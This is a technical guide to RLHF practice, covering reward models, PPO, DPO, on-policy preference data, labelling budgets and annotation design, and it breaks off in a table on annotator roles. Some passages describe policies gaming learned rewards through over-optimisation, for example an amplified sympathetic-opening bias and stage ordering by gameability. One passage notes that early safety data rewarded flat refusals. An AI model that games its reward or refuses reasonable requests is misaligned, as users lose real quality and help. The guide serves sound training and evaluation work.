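# Implementing RLHF in practice: collecting preference data, checking reward models and keeping training stable

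## How RLHF works and where it is used today

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that get high scores from it. The method began in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by asking people to choose between short clips of play. From 2019 researchers at OpenAI applied it to text, first to the style of short continuations and later to summaries, and in 2022 they used it for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with nearly the same procedure, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF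 with making that release possible.

### The three stages

Pretraining on a large amount of text teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text, but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. The output names George W. Bush, then continues with a governor, a senator and scraps of unrelated web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had later training, answers in two sentences and stops. The InstructGPT recipe uses three stages to turn a pretrained model into one that answers.

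One of Lambert's examples can illustrate all three. A user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Response A is blunt advice to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Response B is warmer, with reassurance that stress is a normal reaction and advice to do one practice run, pick the one or two points that matter most, then rest.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Engineers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers token by token. If the dataset includes an answer like B for a prompt like the presentation one, training makes that answer's exact words more likely. Afterwards the model replies in the right format, but the quality varies. The presentation prompt might produce A on one draw and B on the next. SFT provides no training signal that B is better than A.

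That information arrives in the second stage. An annotator reads A and B side by side and picks B. The prompt, with B marked as chosen and A as rejected, makes one preference pair. Thousands of such pairs train the reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model that puts out a single number instead of text. To connect numbers with choices, practitioners assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

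$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose B scores 1.4 and A scores 0.4. The gap is 1.0, and 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer B in 73% of comparisons. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2.0 gives 88% and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

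In the third stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model in training, and a frozen copy of it stays behind as the reference model. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

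The first term is the average score of the responses *y* that the policy π writes to prompts from the training set *D*. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence measures that movement in nats. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model, averaged over many responses written by the policy. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted for each nat. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy trying varied responses instead of settling early on one kind, and it keeps the policy's output close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. Farther from that text, the scores become unreliable and the policy can drift into over-optimisation, where the score rises while real quality falls.

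This objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If B scores 1.0 higher than A, the odds of B against A therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A real run only approximates the ideal policy, but a small β still turns modest differences in score into near-certainties.

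According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

### Why people compare responses instead of writing a scoring rule

It is hard to write down what makes a good answer in a form that a program can score, though doing so would be simpler than collecting preferences. For the presentation prompt, a rule that rewarded sympathetic phrases would favour a response made of nothing else, and a rule that rewarded practical steps would also give points to A. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses humour as its example, because people recognise a funny response but nobody can state criteria that an optimiser could use. SFT also avoids the need for a rule, but someone has to produce good answers for the model to imitate, and the model never sees a bad one marked as bad. Telling a better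 answer from a worse one is much easier than writing the better one, which Lambert considers a main reason why preference data works so well.

However, comparisons lose information. The record is the same whether an annotator slightly prefers B or finds A insulting, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a weakness of the format. "Chosen" also means only "better than the other one", and both responses may be wrong. A reward model that gives every response one number also forces preferences into a single order, so if C scores above B and B above A, C must beat A. Lambert points out that people's measured preferences do not always follow this rule. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore treat the Bradley–Terry model as an assumption about how people's goals produce their choices, which a team could relax or replace.

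### How early errors grow

Each stage builds on the one before. The SFT model commonly writes many of the responses that people compare, provides the reward model's initial weights, and serves as both the policy's starting point and its reference. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a small SFT mistake that affects the later stages. Training scripts often use the same token to pad short examples to a common length and to mark the end of a response (the EOS token). When the script excludes padding from training, it also excludes the end marker, so the SFT model never learns to stop. Later stages can make this worse because RLHF tends to lengthen responses.

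A weak SFT stage can also prevent reinforcement learning from making progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed the format check and earned the same reward, so the model had no signal to learn from. After a short SFT pass on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, and the model began to learn without any change to the reward function.

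Errors in the reward model are harder to correct. If the model adds 0.5 to any response that opens with sympathy, whether or not the sympathy helps, it raises the predicted preference for that response over an otherwise equal one from 50% to 62%. This bias is easy to miss in an accuracy test. But at β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a sympathetic opening by e⁵, or about 150, so users would see it in nearly every reply. Chaudhari and colleagues expect such errors because the feedback covers a tiny share of possible responses and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the reward model's quality sets an upper bound on the policy's.

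Lambert is less concerned about SFT, and holds that later stages can recover from some noise in its data. The two positions are compatible because preference data adds new information that can correct a poor SFT answer, while no later step in a single pass corrects the reward model. Correcting it requires people to judge the new policy's outputs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams rarely run the pipeline only once, and they keep updating the preference data and reward models. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2.

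### DPO and training on checkable answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same preference pairs but trains no separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above gives a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly to predict which response people chose.

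The full pipeline with PPO typically holds three or four models in memory, by Huang and colleagues' count, and has to generate new text throughout training. DPO needs fewer models and generates no text during training, which saves considerable memory and computation. However, its policy learns only from responses already in the dataset and gets no feedback on what it would write now. Lambert reports that DPO opened preference training to groups with small budgets, but that methods based on reinforcement learning still "continue to win out", though he concedes that their advantage is hard to quantify.

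Some responses can be scored without predicting human preferences. If a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program can extract the final answer, compare it with 77, and assign a reward of 1 or 0. Unit tests do the same for code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop from RLHF's third stage but replaces the reward model with a checking program. A policy has much less room to exploit a sound checker than a learned score, and many teams that train reasoning models this way have dropped the KL penalty.

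| | RLHF | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Reward model trained on preference pairs | The preference pairs themselves | A program that checks the answer |
| Responses the policy learns from | Its own, sampled during training | Those already in the dataset | Its own, sampled during training |
| Typical use | Tone, clarity, helpfulness | The same, with less computing power | Mathematics, code, precise instructions |

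### RLHF in current practice

Early in 2023, RLHF attracted most of the interest in post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. It is now one stage of a longer sequence, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers takes a large and growing share of the computing power. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe from Amazon with eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. The team ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could game each reward. RLHF goes last, where it has the least time to do damage, because its reward is a judgement of open-ended quality and is the easiest to game.

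That final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. On three search benchmarks, the score slipped from 37.2 to 37.1, stayed at 51.1, and fell from 54.0 to 51.4, so the stage did little harm to skills built in earlier training. These results come from one training run, and a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the gains are weaker evidence about human readers. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human labels. Much of the work now called RLHF reuses old human feedback, borrows it from elsewhere, or replaces it with a model's.

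How much a team trains on preferences depends on what its model is for. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using both kinds of reinforcement learning, with checking programs for some tasks and, for tasks that no program can check, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. Mellum 2 was trained without RLHF. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data had a programmatic check, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the noise of a learned reward model could have dominated training. *What Broke & Why* describes skipping preference training as common for reasoning and agent work. Human comparisons are still in demand for general assistants. In its June 2026 system card (a public report on a model's training and testing) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers,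 though it does not disclose how much of the training depends on them.

### The implementation guides and their evidence

Anyone setting up RLHF will rely on a handful of public guides, which differ in the evidence supporting their advice. Lambert's book is the broadest and most current. A print edition came out in July, and the web version (dated 29 November 2026) is still being revised. Lambert worked on openly released models including Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and OLMo, and the book draws on that experience and on a wide reading of papers and laboratory reports. Much of its advice is therefore informed judgement that has not been tested in controlled comparisons. Lambert warns that published results in the field are often noisy and hard to reproduce, and tells readers to consult several papers on any topic.

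Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's 2019 code and compares the learning curves on two stylistic tasks, sentiment and descriptiveness, with responses of just 24 tokens. The curves nearly match, which is good evidence that the new code behaves like the original. It is much weaker evidence that each detail on the list is necessary, because copying a setting doesn't show whether training would work without it.

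Huang and colleagues later reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds and all with the same learning rate, and had GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. GPT-3.5 preferred the larger models' summaries more often. The repeated seeds make this evidence firmer than most, but it covers only one task, which they chose because summaries are short and easy to evaluate. Settings that worked there may not suit long answers.

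Zheng and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, wrote the first "Secrets of RLHF" report, which covers PPO; a second covers reward models. They come closest to testing individual choices, because they compared the stability of many PPO variants on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their experiments date from 2023, before reasoning models with very long responses.

Far less information is available about collecting human comparisons. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected.

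## Choosing the prompts and responses to compare, and planning the collection

Before collecting comparisons, a team has to choose the prompts and the models that will answer them. If no prompt in the dataset resembles the one about the presentation, the reward model has no data on whether people want the blunt answer or the warm one, so its score is a guess. The evidence on both choices comes mostly from company reports and from experiments that used a language model in place of the annotators.

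### Choosing prompts

The prompts should resemble the requests that the finished model will receive. Logged conversations are the closest match, but a few popular topics can dominate them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta prepared traffic from its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta removed conversations that failed privacy and safety filters, then grouped the rest by similarity and pruned near-duplicates. It also required at least 10% of samples to be the first turn of a conversation and limited each character to 3% of samples. Those figures suit a product built around characters, but any team can set similar limits for its own languages, tasks and conversation lengths.

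A team without user traffic can ask annotators to write prompts. Meta did this for its 2023 chat model, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives prompt variety as the main reason for choosing simple two-way comparisons. Annotators began with easy requests and moved to harder ones over the following weeks. Once a first reward model exists, it can help find difficult prompts. Nie and colleagues favour reinforcement learning prompts whose responses get low or widely varying scores. A team could use the same filter to choose prompts for annotators.

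New prompts seem to help more than extra pairs on old ones. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a test on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. Four responses can form six pairs, so the team could expand the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts. This left average performance about the same and slightly lowered scores on three benchmarks, while adding new prompts brought noticeable gains. The team trained with DPO on labels from a language model, so a reward model trained on human labels might benefit more from the extra pairs.

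The same report's results on reusing prompts from SFT are less clear. In one comparison, prompts that SFT had not used did slightly better than reused ones. But in another, adding unused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, lowered the average score from 62.27 to 61.55. These differences are too small and inconsistent to support a firm rule.

Helpfulness and safety need separate prompts and instructions. Llama 2's safety annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts and also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

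*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early safety data. Annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of two, and the conversation continued from that reply. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but after the first turn there were no examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. Anthropic later recommended having annotators choose the response that improves the conversation instead. The final mix also needs both helpfulness and safety data, because reward models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on comparisons of the other.

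Test prompts should be set aside before any training. Meta reserved 1,000 comparisons from every Llama 2 batch. The split should keep whole conversations together. Each of Anthropic's conversations typically produced about four comparisons, and a random split would put parts of the same conversation in both training and test data. A second test set from a different source can reveal problems that don't show up in the first. A reward model scored the twelfth version of Meta's character model higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a live trial of the new version, a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%.

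### Sampling the responses

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At a low temperature, two responses from one model may be almost identical, so the annotator has nothing to choose between. At a high temperature they differ more, but some will be incoherent. For Llama 2, Meta took the two responses from different model variants and also varied the temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests four to eight responses per prompt, from several models, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, but offers this as a rule of thumb, without measurements. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a simpler setup, with two responses from the current policy at 0.7. A team can choose a temperature by reading a few dozen pairs at each setting and picking the lowest one at which the responses differ in substance.

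The two responses should be close in quality, but not nearly tied. If one is gibberish, every annotator will choose correctly and the reward model will learn only to recognise gibberish. When the responses are nearly tied, the label is close to random. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

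Many teams therefore drop near-ties. Anthropic excluded comparisons with the weakest available preference, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". This leaves fewer fine distinctions in the data, and a reward model needs those once the policy writes mostly good responses.

Large differences in length or formatting also make preferences hard to interpret. If the warm answer to the presentation prompt is always three times as long as the blunt one, the reward model's training data can't separate a preference for warmth from a preference for length. Nie and colleagues filter pairs by the difference in length and in the number of emoji. It is cheapest to filter pairs before paying for labels, and *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes filtering as a separate step between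 generating responses and sending them to annotators.

### Why the responses should come from the current model

In reinforcement learning, on-policy data is generated by the current version of the policy. For preference data, Lambert uses the term more loosely to mean responses from the current family of models, such as the SFT checkpoint that RLHF will start from.

The reward model has to rank the responses that the policy will write. Suppose most of its training pairs compare a blunt answer with a warm one. RLHF soon produces a policy whose answers are always warm, and the reward model must then rank warm answers by whether their advice is useful. Few of its training pairs make that comparison, so its scores become less reliable when the policy's further training depends on them.

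In Meta's tests, SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model, agreed with people on 75.7% of comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset but on only 52.8% of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Meta's own model reached 63.2% on the helpfulness comparisons. The two datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions as well as in the source of their responses, so the source explains only part of the drop.

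Anthropic ran the experiment closest to full RLHF. It trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first dataset compared responses from Anthropic's initial model. The second came equally from the initial model, best-of-n sampling (usually with n at 16), and policies that had already been through RLHF. Anthropic then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. Dataset size can't explain this preference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data either. The mixed data was also more varied, and Anthropic notes that its annotators had probably improved by the time the later data came in.

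The Tülu 3 team held the prompts fixed and varied only which models wrote the responses. One dataset had no responses from the team's SFT model. In a second, every pair had one response from the SFT model and one from another model. A third combined the two. Including the SFT model's responses improved the average benchmark score. Here too the team trained with DPO and used GPT-4o as the judge, so the result is only weak evidence of how a separate reward model would behave.

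*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, tested outside data more directly. Training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses improved results in 10 of 14 settings. When the researchers repeated the pipeline with responses from a different model, aya-3B, the gain was at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The gap appeared with every outside model they tested, so poor responses from one of them probably don't explain it.

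Lambert nevertheless calls the need for on-policy data "not well documented", and infers it partly because Llama 2 and early versions of Claude went through several rounds of collection. He also cites *RewardBench 2* (2025), which trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Performance dropped sharply when a reward model had learned from different prompts from those used to train the policy, or had started from a different base model. That is good evidence for matching the prompts, but the experiment didn't vary the source of the responses separately.

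These results favour including the current model's responses, but don't establish what share of the data they should make up. Data from other models can still be useful. Meta saw no harm from keeping public comparisons in Llama 2's reward-model data, and thought they might help the reward model generalise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which a team generates one batch from the current model before training and mixes it with existing data, so that no judge is needed during training. The order may matter, since *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that training on the model's own responses first and on outside data last failed to fix the mismatch.

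### Collecting in rounds

On-policy data goes out of date as training changes the policy, so teams usually collect a batch, retrain the reward model and policy, and use the new policy to generate the next batch. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta hired more annotators and the existing ones became faster. The first seven batches made up only 20% of the total, so most of the data came from later, better models. The comparisons also became harder and the share of near-ties rose sharply, but the reward model's accuracy was still improving with more data at the end.

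Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week for about five weeks in this phase and collected 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons. Each time, it mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so Anthropic had annotators work with several snapshots at once to keep the data varied. Its final reward model correctly ranked 74% of test comparisons from the initial model but only 67% of those from the RLHF policies, another sign that better responses are harder to rank.

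Preference data from earlier rounds is worth keeping. Up to the third RLHF version of Llama 2, Meta fine-tuned each version only on the best responses from the one before, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding top responses from all earlier versions fixed this. For Llama 3, which went through six rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. The difference makes sense because a reward model benefits from training on responses of every quality, while DPO trains the model to imitate the responses in its data.

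Nie and colleagues at Meta went through 15 versions of their model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight after it. Each deployment supplied fresh conversations for the next round, and trained annotators provided the main preference signal. In live trials, seven of the eight versions after launch increased use of the product, which was Meta's target but isn't the same as giving better answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that production teams also revise their evaluation prompts and safety policies as they go.

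At the other extreme, Chang and colleagues took only the prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 public dataset, and scored their policy's responses with an open reward model. The policy trained on its own responses, but the reward model had not been trained on human comparisons of them. The improvements on Arena-Hard described earlier suggest that this can work for a single short stage.

### Buying data from a vendor

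Most teams that want human labels hire a company to supply them. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks finding out where the instructions are unclear, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

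That leaves little time to build anything once deliveries begin. Before the first one arrives, the buyer needs:

- written instructions that the vendor has agreed to
- a reliable service through which annotators can get responses from the current model
- training code that can take in a new batch within days
- evaluations sensitive enough to show whether a batch helped
- a plan for what to change if it didn't.

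In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert stresses that using even simple preference data requires a robust post-training recipe. It is sensible to test the whole pipeline on a public preference dataset before signing a data-collection contract. Otherwise, a team can still be paying for comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust in the last weeks of collection.

Postponing is rarely easy, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and coding. New customers with small budgets may have to wait. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that standard terms often prohibit releasing the resulting data or models. Delivery and release rights are therefore worth settling in the contract.

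### A worked budget

The cost of labelling is the number of pairs times the number of labels per pair times the price per label. Lambert puts the price of a human label at $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives $2 to $5 per comparison and recommends three annotators per pair, while *ResponseRank* (2025) treats one label per pair as typical.

Assume a price of $4 per label and a budget of $480,000, which buys 120,000 labels. Assume also that:

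- the pairs arrive in six equal deliveries, and the team discards half of the first two
- 26% of the remaining pairs are ties and go unused, which is the rate of ties that *ResponseRank* reports for MultiPref, a public preference dataset
- the team reserves 1,000 usable pairs from each delivery for testing.

| Plan | Pairs bought | After discards and ties | Left for training | Cost per training pair |
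|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 120,000 | 74,000 | 68,000 | $7.06 |
| One label, plus two more on every tenth pair | 100,000 | 61,667 | 55,667 | $8.62 |
| Three labels per pair | 40,000 | 24,667 | 18,667 | $25.71 |

In the first plan, only 57% of the pairs end up in training, so each training pair costs $7.06 instead of $4. Every pair also has just one label, so the team can't measure how often its annotators agree. The second plan produces 18% fewer training pairs, but 10,000 pairs get three labels each, which is enough to estimate agreement. The third plan produces cleaner labels, and the table somewhat understates its yield because a majority vote would settle some of the ties. But it covers far fewer prompts, which is a poor trade unless single labels are very noisy.

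The price per label matters more than any other assumption. The same 120,000 labels would cost $120,000 at $1 each and $1.2 million at $10, excluding engineers and the computers that generate the responses. At $4 per label, labelling each comparison once in a collection the size of Llama 2's would cost about $5.7 million.

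## Designing the comparison task: questions, scales and written instructions

Once a team has its prompts and responses, it has to decide what to ask annotators about them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that people variously take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. For the presentation prompt, an annotator who reads it as actionable may choose the blunt answer, while one who reads it as supportive will choose the warm one. Each would probably make the same choice again, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. The team has to prevent it through the question, the scale and the instructions.

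### Rankings or ratings

A rating scores one response on its own, for example 4 out of 5. A ranking puts two or more responses to the same prompt in order. Ratings can show that both responses are poor, which a ranking can't. But they require annotators to use a 4 to mean the same thing across thousands of unrelated prompts. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, reports that teams commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information.

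Even one person's ratings can be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. When the same annotator rated both versions, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rate, but they show how much wording can affect a rating.

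In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise choices for the same responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Annotators could also call a pair equal. The researchers then checked whether people chose the response with the higher rating. Across 500 human comparisons, the ratings and choices matched only 40.6% of the time.

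That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between one annotator's choice and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. The same scoring gives about 63% agreement between the two formats. Much of the mismatch could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

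The format had a clearer effect on evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive at that scale. They used each reward model for best-of-64 sampling and compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged the responses side by side, the win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with ratings and 45.1% with rankings. When people rated each response separately, the gains were 5 points with ratings and 4.3 with rankings. Evaluating in the same format as the training data can therefore overstate the improvement, so it is sensible to run the final evaluation in both formats.

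Annotators can also rank more than two responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the labeler reads nine texts instead of the 72 that separate comparisons would require. However, all 36 pairs share one prompt, and the Tülu 3 results suggest that extra pairs on old prompts add little. Nine long answers are also hard to keep in mind. Comparing two responses at a time is a safer default unless the responses are short.

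### Scales, ties and strength of preference

The simplest scale has two options, A or B, which is quick and provides everything the basic Bradley–Terry formula needs. Longer scales also record how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point version that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version with no midpoint, which Anthropic used in early work on Claude. Teams often reduce ratings from either scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The finer ratings are worth collecting only if the team will use them, for instance to drop weak preferences or weight strong ones more heavily in the loss.

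Allowing ties leaves fewer usable pairs, and Bansal and colleagues' annotators called 30.9% of pairs equal. But without a tie option, many of those pairs would get near-random labels.

Ties can also occur after a team removes the tie option. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs, each rated by three to five annotators on a six-step scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. When some annotators find A slightly better and others find B slightly better, the rounded average can still be zero. NVIDIA leaves those pairs out of reward-model training.

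NVIDIA also told annotators to mark the shorter response as slightly better when they saw a tie. This rule makes labels more consistent, but the labels for those pairs reflect only length. A reward model could learn from them that brevity is good in itself. With a tie option, the team could have identified those pairs and dropped them.

Strength labels may also mean different things in different groups of annotators. The vendor Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, science and code parts of the dataset, where preferences cluster around "better" on either side. Another vendor, Translated, managed the multilingual part, where preferences cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Setting a single minimum strength for keeping comparisons would discard far more of Translated's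 work than Scale AI's, so teams should look at each vendor's distribution before choosing a cutoff.

Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because researchers have rarely studied how small changes affect answers. On the available evidence, a scale with two steps on each side and a tie is a reasonable default. It lets annotators separate clear preferences from slight ones without requiring finer distinctions than they can make consistently.

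### One overall judgement or separate attributes

An overall judgement lets annotators weigh accuracy, tone and length together, but does not record how they weighed them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much different kinds of error lowered overall scores. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a separate group marked whether the same responses contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt had much smaller effects, so a model trained on the overall scores would get only a weak signal to avoid them.

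Asking about accuracy separately helps only if annotators check it. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, without telling the annotators. The researchers also checked a subset of the responses themselves.

| Style of response | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
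| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The researchers' labels are imperfect, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap of more than 22 points. Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than three minutes. That is very little time to read two responses, look up their claims and check for several other errors.

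Judgements of separate attributes also influence one another. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that had been written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked these responses as less factual, perhaps because a bad first impression affected their other judgements.

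Question order also affects scores. When people checked for errors before giving an overall score, that score matched the errors more closely. The accuracy question should therefore come first if the overall label is meant to reflect accuracy. If the team wants a reader's unprompted reaction, it should ask the overall question first or have a different group answer it.

Hosking and colleagues paid twice as much per pair for error checks as for overall scores, so a long list of attributes can use up much of a labelling budget. A practical compromise is to ask every annotator for one overall preference, and to ask about specific attributes only when the answers will affect a decision. A smaller group with subject knowledge and more time can check difficult facts.

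### Written reasons and edited responses

A short written reason shows what an annotator was paying attention to. NVIDIA asks annotators to explain each preference in 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues searched these reasons for common words and found that about half mentioned correctness, half mentioned coherence and nearly a third mentioned length. Length came up in 38.0% of the reasons for code and 31.3% of those for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the coding instructions, which told annotators to check for enough explanatory comments.

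Annotators' reasons are therefore useful for testing an instruction document. If half the annotators say they chose the warm presentation answer for its friendliness and the other half say they chose it for its practice plan, the team can see that they understand the task differently. But the reasons annotators give don't reliably explain their choices. An annotator who trusted a response because it sounded confident will probably write "more accurate".

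Teams can also ask annotators to improve the better response. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators either edited the chosen response or prompted the model to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen and rejected. In the presentation example, an annotator might keep the warm answer but replace a vague suggestion with a definite time for the practice run. Because the two versions differ in little else, comparing them gives more precise information than comparing two unrelated answers. But editing takes longer and requires good writers, and text that a person has rewritten is not quite what the policy would produce.

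In the lecture on preference data, Lambert also lists written critiques and labels on individual words or passages. These give the model more to learn from than a single choice, but they are harder to collect, and Lambert says teams don't use them much.

### Whose judgement the label records

Before writing the question, a team has to decide whose standard annotators should apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three annotator roles that companies often mix without noticing.

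Under the extension model, annotators judge as the designers would if they had time to label everything themselves. The designers can overrule any label that doesn't match their intentions. Under the evidence model, annotators provide information about something the designers don't get to decide, such as a fact about the safe dose of a medicine or a community's view on whether a word is offensive. Under the authority model, annotators have a right to settle the question because they represent the public. The designers have reason to follow the annotators' decision even if they think it's wrong.

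The presentation pair needs a different question in each case:

| What the label is | A suitable question | What to do if the team disagrees | Where Coyne would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | Which response better fits our guidelines on tone? | Correct the label and clarify the guidelines | Style |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is the advice about sleep correct? | Check the fact | Accuracy |
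| Evidence about people's views | Which response would most people in this situation prefer? | Keep the label, because disagreement is part of the finding | Offensiveness |
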